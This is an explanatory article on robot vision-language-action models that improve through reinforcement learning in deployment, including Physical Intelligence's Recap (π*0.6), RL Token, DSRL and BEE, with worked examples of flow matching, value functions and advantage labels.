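# Robot vision-language-action models that improve from their own experience in deployment

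## Robot models trained on demonstrations and where they fall short

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Given a picture of a table and the words "fold the shirt", it produces motor commands for the next second or so. The robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with a new picture. Roboticists train most VLAs on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. They then stop updating the model, so it doesn't learn from the robot's mistakes. Since late 2025, several groups have continued training their models on what the robots do in deployment. In this literature, "deployment" means running the robot on the target task after its general training, usually with an operator nearby.

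### From pictures and words to movements

The name VLA dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. As Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google's researchers took a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and trained it further to output robot commands. Each command was a short string of whole numbers that encoded where to move the gripper, how to turn it and how far to open it. After each command, the arm moved a few inches and the model received a new image. To produce the robot training data, people steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. The web training enabled a robot to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot data.

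Commands written as text work better for slow pick-and-place tasks than for delicate ones. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, therefore adds an "action expert" to the vision-language network, a second part that only generates movements. The vision-language network has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) and the action expert has 300 million. The model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of 50 future movements, which the robot carries out at up to 50 a second. Black and colleagues pretrained the model on about 10,000 hours of robot data and then applied supervised fine-tuning, further training to imitate recorded actions on one task. The design is still in use. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter model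 and trains only the part that generates actions.

The action expert has to cope with tasks that have more than one right answer. One person folds the left sleeve first and another the right, and a network that averaged their recordings would reach for the middle of the shirt. Flow matching gets round this by turning random noise into a movement in several small steps. In training, the engineers take a demonstrated chunk A and an equally long list of random numbers ε, and blend the two:

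x(τ) = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · A

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from pure noise to the demonstration, with velocity A − ε. The network learns to predict that velocity from the blend, τ, the images and the instruction. Suppose a chunk were a single number, with a demonstrated movement of 0.6 and noise of −0.4. At τ = 0.3 the blend is −0.1, and the network should predict a velocity of 1.0.

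When the robot is working, it has no demonstration to blend with the noise, so its computer starts from fresh noise alone. It runs the network to get a velocity, moves the numbers a small way along it, and repeats. Black and colleagues take ten such steps per chunk, and *ScaleVLA* takes four. Depending on the noise drawn, the result may be a left-sleeve or a right-sleeve movement.

### Why imitation stalls

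Suppose folding a shirt takes 50 steps, the robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result. The chance of a good fold is then 0.99^50, or about 60%. To reach 95%, the robot would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

That sum is optimistic because it assumes that a near miss doesn't make the next step harder. A slightly misplaced grip leaves the shirt bunched in a way that no demonstration contains, so the next movement is more likely to go wrong and leave the shirt even less like the demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. At a 1% error rate over 50 steps, compounding errors could lead to an average of 25 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if errors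 were independent.

The theoretical results are worse for physical motion. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, and the learned policy is simple, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. (A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that chooses the robot's next action.) The paper's experiments are more encouraging for builders of VLAs, because policies that generate actions from noise were less affected, and action chunks helped further. Widely spread demonstrations also help, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunks and deliberately varied data as remedies. Black and colleagues had come to a similar view from practice. Clean demonstrations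 seldom include mistakes, so they do not teach recovery. The π0 recipe therefore pretrains on messier data before fine-tuning on clean demonstrations.

Even a model that copied its demonstrations perfectly would copy their flaws. People are slower when they steer a robot by remote control than when they use their hands, and they sometimes fail. In *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), human operators built an inverted pyramid in only 52% of attempts. Engineers can discard the failed recordings, but the successful ones still contain hesitations, and a model trained to imitate them will hesitate as well.

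### Corrections from a person who takes over

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to remedy compounding error. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on all the labels so far before acting again. The training data therefore include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. With this method, mistakes grow only in proportion to the task's length, provided the expert could recover from the learner's errors within a few steps.

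People find this kind of labelling awkward because they must either say what they would do while not in control, or share the controls with a policy that takes them back at random. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced a human-gated version, in which the operator watches, takes over when the policy is heading for trouble, steers back to a safe situation and returns control. Only the takeover enters the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a car weaving between stationary vehicles, in simulation and on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. Each method started from 10,000 expert labels and gained up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than either the original DAgger or plain imitation, measured by collisions and how often it left the road.

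With the shirt, an operator making a correction might see the collar turning under, take the controls, flip it up and let go. The method needs an operator who is watching at that moment and can react in time, so it is not yet suited to unattended use. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) add that a takeover disrupts the robot's work, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to improve overall speed. Human-gated DAgger also discards everything the policy did on its own, good or bad.

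### Learning from the outcome

Reinforcement learning uses those discarded stretches. It learns from rollouts, each a full recording of the robot attempting the task once under its own policy. A reward, which is a number that measures how well an attempt went, replaces the teacher's example. Often it records only success or failure at the end. Amin and colleagues also subtract one point for every time step, so that a quick fold scores better than a slow one, and they give a failed fold a large penalty.

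A single score after several minutes of folding does not show which movements were responsible for it. Engineers therefore train a value function, a network that predicts from the current situation how well the attempt will turn out. Suppose the robot loses one point per second, and the shirt is lying flat with a predicted value of −60, meaning a minute still to go. The robot spends five seconds folding in the left sleeve, and the value function now predicts −45. The advantage of that movement, or how much better it turned out than predicted, is the reward collected plus the new value minus the old one: −5 − 45 + 60 = +10, a saving of ten seconds. If the robot had instead dragged the shirt askew in those five seconds, lowering the predicted value to −70, the advantage would have been −15, even if the attempt ended well.

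A critic makes its prediction for a particular action before the robot takes it. For the flat shirt, it might predict −50 for folding in the left sleeve and −75 for tugging at the hem. Subtracting the value of the situation, −60, again gives advantages of +10 and −15.

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of past attempts, such as last month's recordings of a robot handling shirts. Online reinforcement learning continues training as new attempts come in, so a bad habit the robot picks up in the morning can affect the data it collects by the afternoon. Some groups alternate, collecting a batch of attempts with a frozen model, then training the model before sending the robot out again.

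### The missing probability

Many reinforcement learning methods apply advantages in the most direct way. They make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less so. To do this they need the probability that the policy assigned to the action it took. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *πRL*, explain why this is easy for some VLAs. A model that writes actions as text computes a probability for every symbol anyway, and a model that outputs an average movement and a spread has a textbook formula. A flow-matching model outputs only velocities. The probability of the finished chunk depends on the noise it started from and on how far the flow has squeezed or stretched the space around it on the way:

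log p(A) = log p(ε) − ∫ tr(∂v/∂x) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

Here v is the predicted velocity, and the trace, tr, adds up how strongly the flow pushes neighbouring points apart. Fifty actions for two six-jointed arms with grippers make 700 numbers, so ∂v/∂x is a 700-by-700 matrix that changes along the path. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the calculation as computationally demanding or intractable for online control. Chen and colleagues point out that it is also inaccurate with only a few steps.

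Much of the later work avoids this obstacle. Chen and colleagues add a little randomness to the generating steps, which gives each noisy step a simple bell-curve probability. *StructRL* (2026) adds the randomness to the finished action instead. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* replaces the probability with the change in the flow-matching training error, which takes little computation. Amin and colleagues do without the probability in Recap, their method for retraining a whole model on its own successes and failures.

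### Robots that practised before VLAs

Robots were learning from their own attempts well before these models. In *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), seven arms at Google made 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins, taking about 800 robot hours over four months. People changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms unattended at night and at weekends. The reward was 1 for a lifted object, checked automatically by camera. Instead of using a separate policy network, the system sampled 64 candidate motions, scored them with a critic, sampled again around the best six and carried out the highest-scoring one. Trained offline on the stored grasps, it picked up 87% of unfamiliar objects. Another 28,000 grasps collected during training raised that to 96%. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to 12 tasks, with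 a learned classifier to judge success from the final image. The robots succeeded 89% of the time when the task was to lift any object at all, but averaged 58% over the 12 tasks. Sharing recordings between tasks greatly improved results on the rarer ones. Success at lifting a toy sausage rose from 3% to 39% when training also used other tasks' failures.

Bousmalis and colleagues came closer to today's systems in 2023. They fine-tuned a general model on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, let the resulting specialist model practise on real robot arms, and trained the next general model on the old data plus the data from this practice. Their model took its instruction as a picture of the finished task, so even a failed attempt could be used for training, as an example of how to reach the state it ended in. On four test tasks, a model trained with the practice data did better than one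 that had only the demonstrations. They showed a single round of this process, in laboratory cages, with imitation as the only training method. People started and stopped the data collection, and the model was not updated while it ran.

Large pretrained models give robots a better starting point for learning from experience. A robot that never succeeds never earns a reward to learn from, so QT-Opt needed a hand-written program with a 15–30% success rate to start learning even a single grasp. A pretrained VLA can already get through a long task occasionally, if clumsily. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model continually on 16 robots and reports that a few hours of robot time typically suffice, on tasks that include three-to-five-minute ones such as making tea. That figure excludes the human demonstrations used to train the pretrained model, so comparing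 it with QT-Opt's 800 hours overstates the improvement. The better start also requires a much larger model. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, with many skills stored in the same weights, compared with 1.2 million in QT-Opt's critic.

The systems that follow differ in how much of the pretrained model they change. Recap and Learning While Deploying train the large model itself. An update to all the weights can alter any behaviour the model has, and Bousmalis and colleagues warned that their fine-tuned specialists might get worse at the original tasks. Other groups keep the pretrained weights fixed and train a small added network, which may adjust the model's actions, choose among several candidates or pick the noise that the flow starts from. Engineers can restore the old model by removing this network. A third approach changes no weights and updates only the record of past attempts that the model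 receives along with its camera images. Deleting an entry from that record ends its influence on what the robot does next.

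## π*0.6: retraining the whole model on its own successes and failures

Recap is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies" (RL is reinforcement learning). Physical Intelligence announced the method in November 2025 along with π*0.6, the model it trained this way. A revised paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference. π*0.6 has the same design as the company's earlier π0.6, which joins a vision-language network of 4 billion parameters to an action expert of 860 million. The only change is an extra line of input text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". During training, this line marks whether a recorded movement turned out better or worse than a set standard. When the robot is working, the line is always "Advantage: positive".

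Amin and colleagues point out that a model that simply copied its past attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes. The label solves this problem by teaching the model to associate clumsy movements with "negative", so engineers can train on them as well as on good ones.

### One round of practice

Before any practice, Amin and colleagues pretrain the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, with the labels already in place. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of a single task, all marked positive, to get a starting policy that succeeds often enough to be worth practising with. Each round of practice goes like this:

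1. Robots attempt the task under the current policy. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when something goes wrong.
2. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.
3. Engineers train the value function on everything collected for the task so far.
4. A computer uses the value function's predictions to work out an advantage for each action chunk.
5. Chunks with a high enough advantage get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". Corrections always get "positive".
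6. Engineers train the VLA on all the data, good and bad, with these labels.
7. The robots run the new model with the label set to "positive", and their attempts become data for the next round.

### Predicting how much is left to do

The reward is −1 for every time step except the last, which scores 0 for a success and a large penalty for a failure. Adding up the rewards from any moment to the end of a successful attempt gives minus the number of steps that were left. The value function learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. It has the same design as the VLA, with a smaller vision-language network of 670 million parameters. Instead of a single number, it outputs a probability for each of 201 bins, which are ranges of possible totals. The prediction is the average over the bins:

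V(o) = Σ p(b | o) · v(b)

Here o is what the robot observes, p(b | o) is the probability of bin b, and v(b) is the total that bin b represents. If the network put 60% on 500 remaining steps and 40% on 750, the value would be −600. Amin and colleagues rescale the totals to lie between −1 and 0 because some tasks take much longer than others, but this example uses plain step counts because they are easier to follow.

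The failure penalty determines how much speed is worth giving up for reliability. If the penalty were 10,000 and a successful attempt had 600 steps to go, an extra percentage point of failure risk would be as bad as 94 extra steps, or about two seconds for a robot that takes 50 steps a second.

A good value function can identify the mistake that led to a failure. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine, at the wrong angle and later has trouble inserting it. If the predicted value falls at the grasp, the grasp gets the "negative" label. In the company's published examples, the predicted value drops when an arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt, and when a robot knocks over a water filter it is fetching from a fridge.

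The value function estimates how attempts like those in its training data turned out from a given situation onward. Unlike a critic, it cannot compare actions before the robot tries them. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a critic might do better, but they found the value function simple and highly reliable.

### From predictions to labels

To score a stretch of movement, Recap compares the prediction at its start with the prediction N steps later:

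A = r(t) + … + r(t+N−1) + V(o(t+N)) − V(o(t))

During practice, N is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts 600 steps to success, so V is −600, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot has come 100 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50. If the robot had fumbled the sleeve and the prediction had risen to 620, the advantage would have been −50 − 620 + 600 = −70. If it had done nothing and the prediction had stayed at 600, the advantage would have been −50.

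The label is "positive" only when the number exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold for each task so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts count as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they raised it until only about 10% did, so even the +50 above might be labeled "negative". In pretraining, they aim for about 30% of the demonstration data to count as positive. They also score each moment in pretraining by how the whole episode turned out, which gives a noisier estimate but needs only one run of the value function.

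### Why asking for "positive" works

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the data:

−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α · log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

π is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action a, ℓ is the instruction, I is the label and α is a weight. Minimising the sum teaches the model to imitate the data both with and without the label. In practice, Amin and colleagues leave the label out of 30% of the training examples instead of using α. Flow matching doesn't give an easily computed probability for a movement, so they use its ordinary training error in place of the logarithm. The method is close to normal imitation training with two extra words in the input.

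The argument that this produces a better policy rests on a result from earlier theory. Call the behaviour recorded in the data π_ref. It is a mixture of people and earlier versions of the model. Now define a new policy that favours actions likely to be improvements:

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · p(I | A)^β

Here p(I | A) is the probability that an action with advantage A counts as an improvement, and β sets how strongly the new policy favours such actions. The result guarantees that π̂ gets at least as much reward on average as π_ref. By Bayes' rule, p(I | A) is proportional to π_ref(a | I, o) / π_ref(a | o). Setting β = 1 and substituting this ratio for p(I | A) cancels π_ref(a | o) and leaves π_ref(a | I, o), which the model learns to imitate under the label "positive".

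Suppose that when the shirt is lying flat, 30% of the recorded actions fold in the left sleeve and 70% tug at the hem, and that 80% of the folds and 10% of the tugs are labeled positive. Out of 100 recorded actions, 24 are positive folds and 7 are positive tugs. A model prompted with "positive" would fold the sleeve 24 times out of 31, or about 77% of the time, compared with 30% in the data.

Increasing β to 2 would raise that to about 96%, with no further training. Engineers run the network with and without the label, multiply the difference by β, and add the result to the output without the label. If the label changes a velocity from 0.4 to 0.6, β = 2 makes it 0.8. Amin and colleagues use values of about 1.5 to 2.5 where it helps, but they rely mainly on the threshold because a high β can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

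The guarantee assumes that the advantages are correct and that the model has learned the labelled behaviour exactly. It also compares the new policy with the whole mixture of behaviour in the data, including the slow demonstrations, rather than with the previous round's policy. A round of Recap can therefore make a robot worse without contradicting the theory.

### Corrections and fresh starts

Amin and colleagues chose to label all human corrections "positive", as DAgger effectively does, rather than score them with the value function like everything else. The model therefore learns to copy the operator's movements. In their preprint, they call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but in the later version, they acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour. If an operator takes over and spends a second working out which way the collar is facing, that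 second scores −50 by the formula. Recap still labels it "positive", so the model learns that pausing there is good.

Corrections also become harder to give as the robot improves. On T-shirts and shorts, where the policy came close to the speed of the expert who collected the data, Amin and colleagues used no corrections. They see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself.

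In every round, both the value function and the VLA start from their pretrained versions rather than from the previous round's weights, which Amin and colleagues found helps to avoid drift. If round two started from round one's weights, any quirks in them would carry over. Restarting loses little, because the model trains again on all the earlier attempts. For the same reason, it doesn't undo labelling errors. A badly folded shirt marked as a success in round one is still in the data in round three.

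Each round takes about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, with runs ranging from 20 to 520 hours. Computing the advantages adds 5–10% to the training time. The robot doesn't need the value function while it works, so π*0.6 responds as fast as a model without Recap. Engineers fine-tune a separate specialist for each task from the same pretrained model.

### Laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes

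Amin and colleagues tested Recap on a stationary robot with two six-jointed arms and three cameras. For each task, they compared the final model with a version that had the same labelled pretraining and then trained on demonstrations of the task, but had not practised it. People judged every attempt against a list of criteria. The table's task descriptions and data counts come from the preprint, and its results appear in both versions of the paper.

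| Task | What counts as success | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 unaided attempts | Throughput up 50% |
| Diverse laundry, scored on button-up shirts | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | Served within 200 seconds with no serious mistake | One round of 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
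| Packaging boxes | Built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell, then doubled |

The T-shirt experiment is the clearest test of whether a robot can improve without anyone showing it what to do. Four robots collected the attempts without human correction, although people still judged the results. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robots faster. The task was easy for the policy, which succeeded most of the time even before the first round.

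The boxes were harder. Success rose in both rounds, but the robots produced fewer boxes per hour after the first, so they must have become slower. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the length of the task, which they say requires more data before performance improves significantly. After the second round, the robots folded and labelled about 90% of the boxes within the time limit. They still made mistakes when putting the finished box on the stack, and most failures came from running out of time.

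For espresso and diverse laundry, the training data included both corrections and unaided attempts, so the main results don't show how much each contributed. Amin and colleagues tested this on T-shirts and shorts, where a model trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one that also learned from the robot's unaided attempts. But the two practice rounds on that task involved no corrections, so the test may better measure the effect of adding practice to demonstrations than the relative value of practice and corrections. The researchers report that the balance between the two varies by task, and that using both generally works best.

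The company also ran the robots for long stretches. One folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. Amin and colleagues count 50 items there and 59 boxes in a factory that packs chocolates. They say the espresso robot worked from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., but the paper gives 13 hours. These runs show that the robots can keep working for long periods, but they don't measure success rates. The measured results come from the settings where the robots had practised, so they don't show how well the improvement would carry over to another café or factory.

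### The collar experiment

Recap can also target a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the starting policy often folded it with the collar facing down. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

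The robot had only a stricter definition of success and about 1,200 tries to learn from, so this would be an easy way to fix a fault that customers complain about. But the experiment used one shirt in one starting position and didn't test whether the robot still folded other clothes as well as before.

It is also unclear how much humans helped. Both versions of the paper say that the robot learned entirely from its own attempts, but the preprint's appendix lists about 1,000 unaided attempts and 658 with corrections for this experiment. If the corrections went into training, the collar result doesn't show that the robot fixed the habit by itself, and the T-shirt experiment is better evidence for learning without corrections.

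### Comparison with two older methods

Amin and colleagues also trained models on the T-shirt and shorts data with two established methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses advantages to adjust the probability of each action directly, while limiting how far the policy can move. The model does not output these probabilities directly, so the team estimated them from the flow-matching error. Advantage-weighted regression imitates every recorded action but gives the better ones more weight, in proportion to the exponential of the advantage. If the scale were 50 steps, a good fold with an advantage of +50 would get a weight of e^1, or 2.7, and a fumble with −70 would get e^−1.4, or 0.25, about a tenth as much. Amin and colleagues object that this discards much of what could be learned from the bad attempts.

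Recap had by far the highest throughput. Advantage-weighted regression produced a policy that had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly. PPO stayed stable only when Amin and colleagues limited it to very small changes to the policy, and then it performed poorly.

The two older methods benefited from data collected by Recap's own improving policies, but they were at a disadvantage in other ways. They started from the ordinary π0.6, without Recap's labelled pretraining, so the results don't isolate the effect of the label during practice. PPO also works best with fresh attempts from the current policy, which real robots can't supply every few updates. The comparison supports Recap as a complete recipe for training in batches on real robots, but it covers one laundry task and comes from the company that built the method. Other groups have since rerun Recap.

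### What still needs people

Amin and colleagues say their system isn't fully autonomous. People judge the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene for the next try, for example by unfolding the shirt. A robot in a customer's laundry room could skip the resetting, since new clothes keep arriving, but someone or something would still have to decide whether each shirt was well folded.

Exploration is another weak point. It is "largely greedy", in the preprint's words, meaning that the robot mostly does what already seems best. It finds new solutions only through randomness in its movements or when an operator steps in. If neither ever leads to a shirt being picked up by the shoulders and folded in the air, the training data contains no recording of that technique to mark positive, however fast it might be. Limited exploration matters less when the starting policy is already sensible.

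Recap also learns in batches, so a robot that keeps dropping a portafilter will go on dropping it until engineers have collected the data and retrained the model. Amin and colleagues would like the model to update while the robots work, though they don't mention that the delay lets engineers test each new model before any robot uses it. They also describe the number of bins, the threshold and the rule for corrections as practical choices that worked, and would like them tested more systematically.

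### What the company has done since

Physical Intelligence's published results from paying customers are for π0.6 with supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method than the Recap training used for π*0.6. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) described two companies that use its models: Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses. Weave found that including its own data in pretraining reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Ultra reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team stepping in when the model got stuck. Those interventions provide data for the next version of the model, so Ultra's robots learn from deployment, but by imitating people. Among Physical Intelligence's published tests of Recap, the chocolate-box test is the closest to commercial use.

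In March 2026 the company introduced RL Token, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged. The following month it released *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a single general model whose training data includes the attempts π*0.6 made during its reinforcement learning with Recap. In place of the advantage label, π0.7's input can state how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch. When the robot is working, the input specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a time that only about the fastest 15% of recorded attempts would beat. This works like "Advantage: positive", except that people score the quality and mark the mistakes, instead of a value function judging the attempts.

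The general model performed about as well as the separate Recap specialists on the tasks from the π*0.6 paper, and completed more boxes and more diverse laundry per hour. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), credits this to distilling the experience generated during Recap training. The evidence for that is suggestive. Performance fell on every task when Ai and colleagues left out all the attempts that robots had made during evaluations. But those attempts came from many models, not just those trained with Recap, so the experiment shows the value of robot experience in general.

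Another of their experiments supports the idea behind the labels. They sorted human laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse without labels, but with labels the model kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality fell. Amin and colleagues had relied on the same idea when they kept the failed attempts.

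π0.7 learns from experience only in the sense that its training data include past robot attempts. Ai and colleagues leave autonomous reinforcement learning on new tasks for future work. In late October 2026, π0.7 was still the most recent named model on Physical Intelligence's list of publications.

That month the company also opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its latest models and run them over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers use it to improve their robots. They collect demonstrations, train a model and test it, then work out why it failed and decide what data to collect next. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, had its robot removing rough edges from spacers used to build the robot itself. The process involves no reward or advantage label.

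## Learning with the pretrained model left unchanged: RL Token and in-context learning

Retraining the whole model, as Recap does, is a lot of work if the robot already does most of a task well and fails only at one delicate step, such as fitting a screwdriver into the head of a screw. Physical Intelligence developed a quicker method for such cases, *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026). It leaves the VLA unchanged during practice and trains two small networks beside it. The actor edits the movements that the VLA proposes, and the critic scores the edited movements.

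### Compressing the VLA's features

A small network can't learn to interpret camera images from a few hundred attempts. The VLA already turns images into useful internal features, but they form a long list of large vectors. Xu and colleagues add an encoder that compresses the list into a single vector, the RL token, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the list from it. They train both to minimise the squared error:

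L = Σ ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖²

Here zᵢ is one of the original vectors, and ẑᵢ is the decoder's reconstruction of it from the RL token and the preceding vectors. Training favours an encoder that keeps details such as the angle of a plug, because the decoder would have trouble restoring them if the encoder dropped them. But the loss gives no extra weight to the details that matter most for the task.

This step uses 1–10 hours of human demonstrations of the task. Xu and colleagues also fine-tune the VLA, π0.6, on these demonstrations, then freeze both the VLA and the encoder. The VLA that stays unchanged during practice is therefore already specialized for one task.

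### Editing the proposed movement

The actor is a plain network of two or three layers. It receives the RL token, the robot's current position, and the first ten of the 50 movements that π0.6 proposes, and it outputs its own version of those ten. Each movement consists of 14 numbers, so the actor outputs 140 numbers in total.

The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The critic, Q, learns by comparing its prediction for a chunk with a target that uses what happened next:

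target = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ⁹·r₁₀ + γ¹⁰·Q(x′, a′)

L_critic = (target − Q(x, a))²

x is the RL token together with the robot's position, a is the chunk that the robot carried out, x′ is the situation afterwards and a′ is the actor's next chunk. The discount γ is slightly below 1, which makes later success worth less. If γ were 0.99, a certain success 100 steps away would be worth 0.37 and one 50 steps away would be worth 0.61. The critic therefore favours speed, even though the reward includes no penalty for time.

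The actor minimises

L_actor = −Q(x, a) + β·‖a − ã‖²

where ã is the VLA's proposal. The first term favours movements with a high predicted score, and the second penalises departures from the proposal. Suppose a movement were a single number, the VLA proposed 0, and the predicted score rose by 2 for every unit of movement. The loss would be −2a + βa², which is lowest at a = 1/β. With β = 10 the actor would move 0.1 away from the proposal, and with β = 1 it would move a whole unit.

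An actor can keep this loss fairly low by copying the proposal ã, especially early in training, when the critic's predictions are poor. To prevent that, Xu and colleagues replace the proposal in the actor's input with zeros in half of the training examples. In those examples, the actor has to produce a movement from the RL token and the robot's position alone.

The researchers tested these choices by removing them one at a time on a task where the robot plugs in an Ethernet cable. Setting β to zero hurt performance the most. Replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary image-recognition network halved throughput. An actor that output one movement at a time could not reliably match the VLA it started from.

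### What the operator does

Each task lasts 30 to 120 seconds, but the hard part takes only 5 to 20. During training, the VLA handles the easy part, and an operator decides when to switch to the actor and marks the result as a success or failure. The operator can also take over to correct the robot. The system then stores the operator's movement both as the action the robot carried out and as ã, replacing the VLA's proposal, so the second term of the actor's loss pulls the actor towards the operator's movement. The critic still scores that movement by how the attempt turned out, whereas Recap labels every correction "positive".

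Practice took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, excluding time spent resetting the scene. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that 15 minutes of data on the Ethernet task took two hours to collect.

Afterwards, engineers can briefly fine-tune the VLA to predict when to switch to the actor, so the robot can do the whole task without an operator choosing the moment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that during training, the method still needs a person to give rewards, make corrections and decide when to switch.

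### Screws, zip ties and connectors

Xu and colleagues tested the hard part of each task by itself, setting up the scene just before that part and running 50 attempts. The screw task requires aligning an electric screwdriver to within a millimetre, with the tip ten centimetres from where the robot holds the tool. Success on this task rose from 20% to 65%, and success at threading a zip tie also rose substantially. The VLA was already reliable at inserting an Ethernet plug and a charger. The main gain on those tasks was speed, with the robot completing the hard part about three times as fast.

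The robot also did the two harder tasks from start to finish. Overall success was lower because small errors in picking things up made the hard part of each task more difficult, but practice still improved success by 40% for screws and 60% for zip ties.

The Ethernet task gives the best evidence that the robot learned something new. After practice, the median insertion took 66 time steps (1.3 seconds), compared with 228 for the VLA alone and 146 for people steering the robot. The mean fell by less, to about half of the VLA's. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. Before practice, the robot often approached the port, backed off, adjusted and tried again. Afterwards it pushed the plug in with one smooth motion, and if the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled it, which it had not seen in any demonstration.

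### DSRL: choosing the noise

An older method influences the VLA through its starting noise. In a flow-matching model, the same starting noise with the same camera images always gives the same movement. DSRL, introduced in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025), trains a small network to choose the noise instead of drawing it at random. If some noise leads to folding the left sleeve of a shirt and other noise leads to tugging at the hem, the network can learn to pick noise that leads to folding.

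DSRL's reinforcement learning treats the noise as the robot's action and the VLA as part of the robot's environment. It only requires setting the noise and reading the movement that the VLA outputs, so DSRL could adapt a model that is accessible over the internet but whose weights are secret.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also found a way to save robot time. They feed the VLA a recorded image with fresh noise and score the resulting movement with a critic trained on movements the robot has made, so the robot doesn't have to carry it out. This roughly halved the number of samples needed in a simulated task, but the experiments on real robots used a simpler version without this step.

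With π0 as the frozen model, a real robot's success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20 after 80 practice attempts. Its success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20 after 65 practice attempts. A smaller model, trained on only ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl, improved from 2 of 10 to 9 of 10 after about 40 practice attempts. The samples are small, but the gains on the toaster and cube tasks are large.

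DSRL can only select among movements the VLA could already produce, whereas RL Token's actor can output any movement if the critic scores it highly enough to justify departing from the VLA's own. On the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues found that DSRL succeeded about as often as RL Token but was much slower. As in the original design, their version of DSRL chose one set of 32 noise values and repeated it for all 50 movements in a chunk, which left little scope for fine adjustments within the chunk.

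### BEE: learning how closely to follow a correction

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in how RL Token handles corrections. When an operator corrects the robot, RL Token stores the operator's movement in place of the VLA's proposal, so the actor trains on some proposals made by a person, though in use it receives only the VLA's. BEE, developed mainly at the robotics company AgiBot, stores both the VLA's proposal and the operator's movement, and trains a "correction model" to predict the difference between them. For each number in the action chunk, this model outputs the average change a person would make and a spread, σ, which is small where people make nearly the same change each time.

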